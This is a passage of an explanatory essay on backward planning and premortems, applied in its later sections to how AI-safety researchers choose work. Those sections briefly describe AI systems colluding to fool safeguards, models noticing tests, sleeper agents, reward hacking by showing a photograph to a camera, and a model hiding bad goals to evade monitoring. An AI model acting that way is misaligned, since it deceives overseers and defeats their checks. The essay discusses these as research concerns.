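The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* reports these benefits only for complex goals, with no difference between backward and forward planning when a goal was short-term or needed only a couple of steps. It suggests that planning backward motivates people because they start by assuming success, whereas forward planners have to think about what might stop them. Wiese and colleagues expected nearly the opposite, that planning backward would make people think more about obstacles. The results can both be true, since a student can expect to finish an essay later and still feel surer of finishing it, but psychologists don't yet agree on why the direction matters.

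Two later master's theses found less benefit from planning backward. Ünlü (2024), in *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, asked 104 people to plan a customer event for an imaginary paper-clip company by putting 19 tasks in order. The event was one month away for some and six months away for others. Backward planners rated the difficulty of planning 4.8 out of 7, against 3.4 for forward planners, and they found their plans no clearer and felt no more motivated. With one month to go, they were less confident of success than forward planners. With six months, they were more confident and felt less time pressure. The thesis's abstract presents these two six-month differences as findings, but neither was statistically significant. The groups had only about 26 people each, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants also received the full list of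 tasks, so planning backward could not help them notice a missing one.

The other thesis, Boulton's *Started from the future now we're here* (2019), is closer to career planning. Boulton asked undergraduates to describe the person they wanted to become and then plan how to get there. Three studies provided some evidence that planning backward increased motivation when this future was near, but none when it was distant. Motivation was higher when each step of the plan depended on the one before. Boulton considered the results inconsistent and advised companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises. None of these studies followed anyone through a career, so they can't show whether people who plan their careers backward end up in better jobs.

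### What premortems do

In a team premortem, the leader announces that the project has failed completely. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on Klein's method, asks staff to picture a failure so embarrassing that they no longer speak to each other. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the whole list has been shared, and the manager uses it to improve the plan. Writing alone first makes it easier to mention something impolite. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for planning air campaigns. A member who had been silent until then said it would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers knew a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

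Klein's article cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good. Advocates often say, based on Klein's article, that premortems make people 30 percent better at identifying why a plan will fail. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study's finding was narrower than this.

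Collins describes a later, more direct test of the premortem by Veinott and colleagues (2010), in which 178 students assessed a university's plan for a swine flu lockdown. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. When they then worked out solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lowering confidence helps if people were overconfident to begin with, but the experiment had no real lockdown to compare the students' confidence with.

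An experiment by Gallop and colleagues (2016), also described by Collins, gives better evidence because it compared the risks people predicted with the problems in a real project. They asked 101 experienced managers and engineers to look for risks in a plan to fit torpedoes with a new type of fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. Expert judges, who didn't know which method each team had used, found more risks that were both original and plausible in the premortem teams' lists. Those teams also identified more of the unexpected problems that had occurred in the historical project the exercise was based on.

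Imagining success does not seem to lower confidence the way imagining failure does. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. The other two groups did not differ significantly.

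Duke co-wrote *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), which found a drawback to imagining failure. In four studies, 2,345 people predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less confident than imagining success did, but it also led them to blame more of the result on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, which gave them little reason to change their plans. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as further research. Duke's full exercise may reduce this problem because it has people consider their decisions as well as luck under both success and failure, but the studies did not test it.

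### How far ahead to plan backward

Some rationalists worry that a long backward plan commits people to one route too early. A chess player who decided in the opening to checkmate with a king and rook at the edge of the board would pass up better chances to win. Good players first build general advantages, such as extra pieces and a safe king, and plan a particular checkmate only near the end. By the same reasoning, a student who doesn't know which career will suit them may do better to gain savings, skills and contacts than to plan a route to one job.

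Japanese naval strategy before the Second World War is a more serious example. Planners expected a war with the United States to end in one great fleet battle, as the war with Russia had in effect ended at Tsushima in 1905. They worked back from that battle to decide which types of ship to build, and planned to use submarines mainly to weaken the American fleet beforehand. Japan made little effort to attack American supply ships or protect its own, and American submarines sank most of the merchant ships Japan lost. American planners had also favoured a decisive battle, but after the losses at Pearl Harbor, American forces advanced from island to island without depending on any single battle.

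The United States also had far more industry and might have won whatever Japan planned. The Japanese planners' mistake may have been to consider only one way for the war to end, which people who plan forward can do too. Their deeper goal was to stop Western powers from breaking up the empire. Working back from that, they could have considered diplomacy, a threat strong enough to deter an attack, an army able to repel one, or control of the sea. Four options are few enough to examine one at a time. Defenders of backchaining therefore argue that the number of options at each backward step matters more than the distance to the goal. Chess has too many options at each step, but planning back from a distant goal may be manageable if only a few routes lead to it.

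Building general advantage can also mislead planners. In the Tet Offensive of 1968, North Vietnam and its allies lost militarily but helped to turn the American public against the war. If American commanders had asked how they could still lose, they might have noticed that public support was one of their few remaining weaknesses.

A planner can reduce the risk of overcommitment by considering several end points and planning only the nearest steps in detail. For example, the founders of a software company may hope to sell it. To do that, they need to release a new version, which means fixing a bug this week. To fix the bug, they need to add a few lines of code today to record what goes wrong. They don't need to plan next year's version in the same detail.

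## Working back from a good outcome with AI

Much AI-safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Some researchers decide what to work on now by first describing a future in which alignment has gone well. They can't consult past cases, the way someone renovating a bathroom can look up how long the last one took, because AI that outperforms people at nearly everything has not arrived yet.

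### Six futures and what they need

*What success looks like* (Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, 2022) sketches six good futures with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It quotes Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who saw "a big vacuum" where descriptions of realistic best cases should be and thought that a vision endorsed by AI companies would be worth billions of dollars.

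| Future | What has to go right | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | A simple mechanism makes AI share human values, and researchers can see inside a model when it fails | One exception could be disastrous |
| Many safeguards work together | Tests, alarms and off switches improve faster than AI systems learn to evade them | Several AI systems might cooperate to fool them |
| An accident wakes people up | A trading AI crashes the stock market, and strict new rules give researchers more time | Governments may not restrict something so useful |
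| Luck | The first transformative AI happens to follow its operators' intentions, and they use it to align later ones | Somebody must still stop every unaligned system |
| The US and China cooperate | They limit development and monitor each other until joint research solves alignment | Any major power could defect |
| One government wins the race | It gets far enough ahead to spend time on safety | Nobody can easily judge the lead, and the winner may misuse it |

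Planners can work back from the future in which the US and China cooperate. Each country will keep to the agreed limits only if it can catch the other cheating, so inspectors need to know who is training large models. Training requires advanced chips, which very few companies can make, and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Governments could use both facts to build a monitoring system, and engineers can start designing one before any treaty exists. Hobbhahn and colleagues list this kind of monitoring among the measures that would help, along with informal diplomacy to build trust.

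They match each future with such measures but give few dates and don't say which measures must come before others. The IEA's roadmap has a figure for electric cars in 2030 that anyone can compare with sales, but these six futures include no such figure. Only some of their assumptions can be checked. In the race scenario, for example, the necessary computing power grows beyond the reach of private companies, but private companies still build the leading models.

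Readers also questioned the links and the end points. One doubted that an accident would help much, because governments would probably restrict how companies use AI but leave them free to develop stronger systems. Another asked who would choose an aligned AI's goals, since its builders might be malicious, or well-meaning but with no idea what to do with it. The authors agreed that they had left this out. A third asked how long any of these successes would last, and one author replied that no realistic scenario seemed more stable than nuclear weapons are today. This is a serious problem for a backward plan, because every step could work and still lead to a future that doesn't last.

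### Orthogonal's plan

In *Orthogonal* (2023), Leake announced a European nonprofit of the same name and expected significant progress on alignment within "months to years". Orthogonal describes backchaining as finding an at least remotely plausible story of how the world survives AI, then working out how to get there. It hoped this would help it avoid questions that might turn out to be the wrong ones, such as what shape human values have.

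Orthogonal's chain starts from a world in which a superintelligent AI does enormous good instead of killing everyone. For that to happen, the first AI that can powerfully pursue a coherent goal must have a goal people chose. It thinks people must write this goal entirely in mathematics. An AI's concepts may change as it learns and improves itself, so a goal that relies on them could come to mean something else. Researchers must then write the goal and design an AI that takes such a goal as input and acts on it.

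Orthogonal's proposed goal is QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. Suppose a researcher opens a file containing a question and, some days later, saves an answer in another file. QACI mathematically locates both files in a model of the world and defines what the researcher would have written if the question had been different. Each answer can supply the next question, so the definition can cover a very long process of thinking that never has to happen. The AI's goal is whatever that process would finally recommend.

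Leake and Persson published the mathematics in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a survey of the field, still listed QACI among the theoretical projects with public results. But nobody has built an AI that could take the formal goal as input, so the longer part of the chain remains undone.

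Orthogonal thought that its plan might save fewer than 10 percent of possible worlds and that humanity would probably die anyway. But it also thought that most of the worlds that survived would do so because of its plan. That last estimate depends on Orthogonal's belief that nobody can align the kind of AI that companies now build. If someone can, a formal goal may be unnecessary.

### Worldbuilding and existential hope

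The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022 with up to $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to describe a 2045 in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, had existed for at least five years. The rules also specified that the world had avoided major wars and other global catastrophes, and that the future looked bright. They wrote a timeline of the years since 2022, stories about ordinary days in 2045, and answers to set questions, including how AGI had stayed safe.

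The timeline resembles a backcast, because entrants knew the end point and had to fill in the years before it. But they could invent a 2031 treaty without explaining why anyone would sign it, and they didn't have to suggest what readers should do next. A reader of *What success looks like* who had summarised some of the winning entries remarked that the contest focused less on alignment than the six futures did.

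Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, and Toby Ord, a philosopher, introduced the term existential hope in 2015 for the chance of something extremely good happening, as a counterpart to existential risk. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit, runs a programme under that name. In 2025 it described two versions of 2035. In one, people mostly build AI tools for particular jobs instead of independent agents. In the other, they put defensive and decentralised technologies first. A funder can favour either approach today, so these scenarios are easier to act on now than the contest's were.

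Both exercises may still change what people consider possible, which was part of Dreborg's case for backcasting. To find out whether they changed what anyone did, someone would have to trace the projects and funding that followed, as Quist did for the Dutch studies.

### Bottlenecks or promising experiments

Most safety research starts from a specific failure, such as the theft of a model. *What does success look like*, a post on LessWrong, argues that researchers also need a success story, because people have to avoid every path to failure but need only one path to success. This makes success sound easier than it is, since people on that path must still avoid the failures along it. The post's more useful point is that researchers can use a success story to find missing work. For example, if they could align an AI to any values, they would still have to choose which ones, and someone who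 works only on preventing theft may never consider that question.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, says that most researchers in the field pick problems because they are easy and neglect the bottlenecks. He sets out his own backward chain in *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his yearly updates. He wants to find a suitable concept inside an AI and make the AI's planning aim at it. That requires methods for reading a model's internal concepts that keep working on new models, and those methods require a theory of which concepts different minds will share.

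Wentworth illustrates the theory with a box of gas. The molecules collide so chaotically that any observer soon loses track of their individual movements. After that, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box help with prediction, even for a superintelligence. If many human concepts likewise capture what remains useful for prediction, an AI will have them too, and researchers can look for them. A commenter objects that the concepts that matter most for human values, such as love and humour, may depend on having a human mind.

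The same commenter thinks the work is going too slowly to meet Wentworth's own expectations. By his account, he spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on one piece of the mathematics, and in 2025 he was still looking for the next. But he is partly protected if he has chosen the wrong plan, because he works on what he considers a bottleneck for many plans. If another researcher found a better way to use a theory of shared concepts, Wentworth's work would still be useful.

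Ethan Perez, who researches alignment at Anthropic, defends working forward. In *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview, he says he often tries something for a few hours, sees whether the result is interesting, and works out its importance along the way. In one project he was paying a data company to write questions that tested whether models expressed a desire for power or had other worrying tendencies, and each round took about a week. He then spent a weekend getting a language model to write the questions, and it produced hundreds of tests.

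Perez thinks this approach is most useful just after a new generation of models appears, when there are many easy discoveries to make. He recommends it less in other situations:

- Some problems have deadlines. If companies must make models resistant to misuse before they can safely build stronger ones, researchers have to take the problems in that order.
- Junior researchers without a mentor may choose directions that don't matter.
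- Slow experiments give too little feedback. Perez is wary of any that take more than a day, or a month to set up.
- Some questions are conceptual. Before a project on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that safety training fails to remove, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what would be worth demonstrating.

A commenter called the method a recipe for "very mediocre projects" that get published and discussed but someone else would have done anyway. Perez replied that they probably disagreed about whether the field is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. He believes that some existing research programmes are promising and understaffed, so a fast worker could double the amount of good work on one of them. He added that anyone who thinks the existing programmes are poor should not follow his advice.

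That reply answers only part of the objection. Any researcher can make the easy discoveries that follow a new model's release, so one who does may only have brought the discovery forward by a few weeks. Those weeks are valuable when a company is about to release the model, but much less valuable for a problem that will matter in ten years.

### Choosing the problem backward and the method forward

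In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer AI models, that is, to work out in full how their internal calculations produce their answers. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team now works directly on problems that must be solved for AGI to go well. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on existing models that stand in for the real problem. The team tries simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and advises designing new ones only when those have failed.

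The team combines the two directions by working back from a good outcome to choose a problem, then forward from whatever methods work. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team's leader, Neel Nanda, supports the change with an example from Anthropic. A Claude model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in the test less reassuring. Anthropic's researchers dealt with this more successfully with a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity than with more complex techniques. Nanda had once hoped for the most ambitious version of interpretability, but he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that it is probably dead. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people now work on pragmatic interpretability.

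*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a team can't pursue understanding and a test score at the same time, because raising the score becomes the priority. Researchers may then improve the score without knowing why their method works or whether it will work on the next model. How much this matters depends on the proxy task. Choosing the task is a step in a backward plan, and someone has to argue that success on it would bring the good outcome closer.

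Fast progress in AI makes long chains less reliable. Perez was paying people to write his test questions until he realised a language model could do it in a weekend. As models improve, more steps will become this easy, so anyone who plans ten steps ahead is likely to work on some that will soon be trivial. Fast progress also leaves less time, and a theory that takes ten years to develop won't help if powerful AI arrives in three. Wentworth expects to hand over some work to AI if time is short, but thinks people will still need enough understanding to tell real progress from convincing nonsense. Orthogonal would add that a method tested on today's models may stop working on much stronger ones, and that short experiments can't rule this out.

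### Breaking a story of disaster

Some safety researchers start from the bad outcome instead. Suppose a bomb is about to explode in a crowded place. Someone who backchains from "nobody gets hurt" might decide to defuse the bomb, realise that they don't know how, and conclude that they should take a class in bomb disposal, which there is no time for. Asking exactly how the explosion would hurt people is more helpful. A timer reaches zero, current flows to the explosive, the casing breaks into fragments, and the fragments hit people standing nearby with nothing in between. Breaking any link in this chain would prevent the injuries, so the people could run away or get behind a wall.

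A common argument for expecting disaster from AI has similar links. Companies build AI systems far more intelligent than people, the systems pursue large-scale goals of their own, those goals conflict with human ones, and the systems end up in control. Companies have strong financial reasons to build such systems, so the first link is hard to break. It is less certain that training must produce large-scale goals, so a researcher could study how to keep an AI's goals narrow.

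adamShimi (2020), in *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment*, gives a way to check whether such a link is realistic. Imagine an AI that earns reward whenever its camera sees a man called Tom smiling. It could cheat by holding a photograph of Tom in front of the camera. Training usually improves a system through many small changes, so the question is whether small changes could lead to this trick. They probably could, because a photograph is simpler than making a real person happy, and once the AI has learned the trick most small changes would lower its score.

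A premortem also starts from failure, but it collects many possible reasons, while this method needs one complete and correct story. If the story is wrong, the work is wasted. For example, someone might prevent an AI from rewriting its own code to remove its restrictions, but leave the real danger untouched. Supporters of the method concede that it also fails if AI will go badly unless people find a specific way to make it go well. In that case there are too many stories to block one at a time, and people learn very little about the rest by ruling out a few.

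A researcher who is unsure whether disaster is the default can divide their time. Suppose that the first hour on either approach is worth as much as the next two, and those two as much as the next four. The value of the work then grows with the logarithm of the hours. If the researcher thinks there is an 80 percent chance that disaster is the default, and spends a fraction h of their time working back from a good outcome, the expected value depends on

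0.8 log h + 0.2 log(1 − h)

This is highest when h is 0.8, so the time should be split in proportion to the probabilities. If extra hours never became less valuable, spending all of them on the more likely case would be better.

### The odds of a long chain

A plan that needs every step to work is less likely to succeed than it may seem. If a plan has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have, its chance of success is 33 percent (0.8^5). On one reading, Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan depends on at least eight conditions. Even if each were 95 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all eight holding would be only 66 percent.

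This is the reason for recent calls for breadth-first safety plans, which include actions that still work when the assumptions behind other actions turn out to be false. Three independent five-step plans would all fail with probability 0.67^3, or 30 percent, so there is a 70 percent chance that at least one works. But safety plans often need the same things, such as enough time before someone builds a dangerous system. If the three plans have steps in common, they tend to fail together:

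| Steps that all three plans share | Chance that at least one plan works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |

Three plans also need more people than one. If dividing the staff lowered the chance that each step succeeds from 80 to 70 percent, the chance that at least one of three independent plans succeeds would be 42 percent, still better than a single well-staffed plan. At 65 percent per step, it would fall to 31 percent, and concentrating on one plan would be better.

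Adding backups within a plan can be more efficient than making several separate plans. If each of the five steps has an independent backup that is also 80 percent likely to work, a step fails only when both versions fail, which happens 4 percent of the time. The whole plan then has an 82 percent chance of success (0.96^5). This takes ten pieces of work, whereas three separate plans take fifteen and give only a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds. However, each backup must fit the rest of the plan and fail for different reasons than the original step.

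Google DeepMind's plan has some breadth of this kind. The company tries to train models that don't pursue harmful goals, and it also monitors and restricts them in case the training fails. It expects to use AI to help align later AI, which could work if the helper is aligned, if people can easily spot when it isn't, or if it can do the job safely without being aligned. But a model clever enough to hide bad goals during training might also evade the monitoring. Both defences would then fail for the same reason, so the second would add much less protection than it would if their failures were independent.
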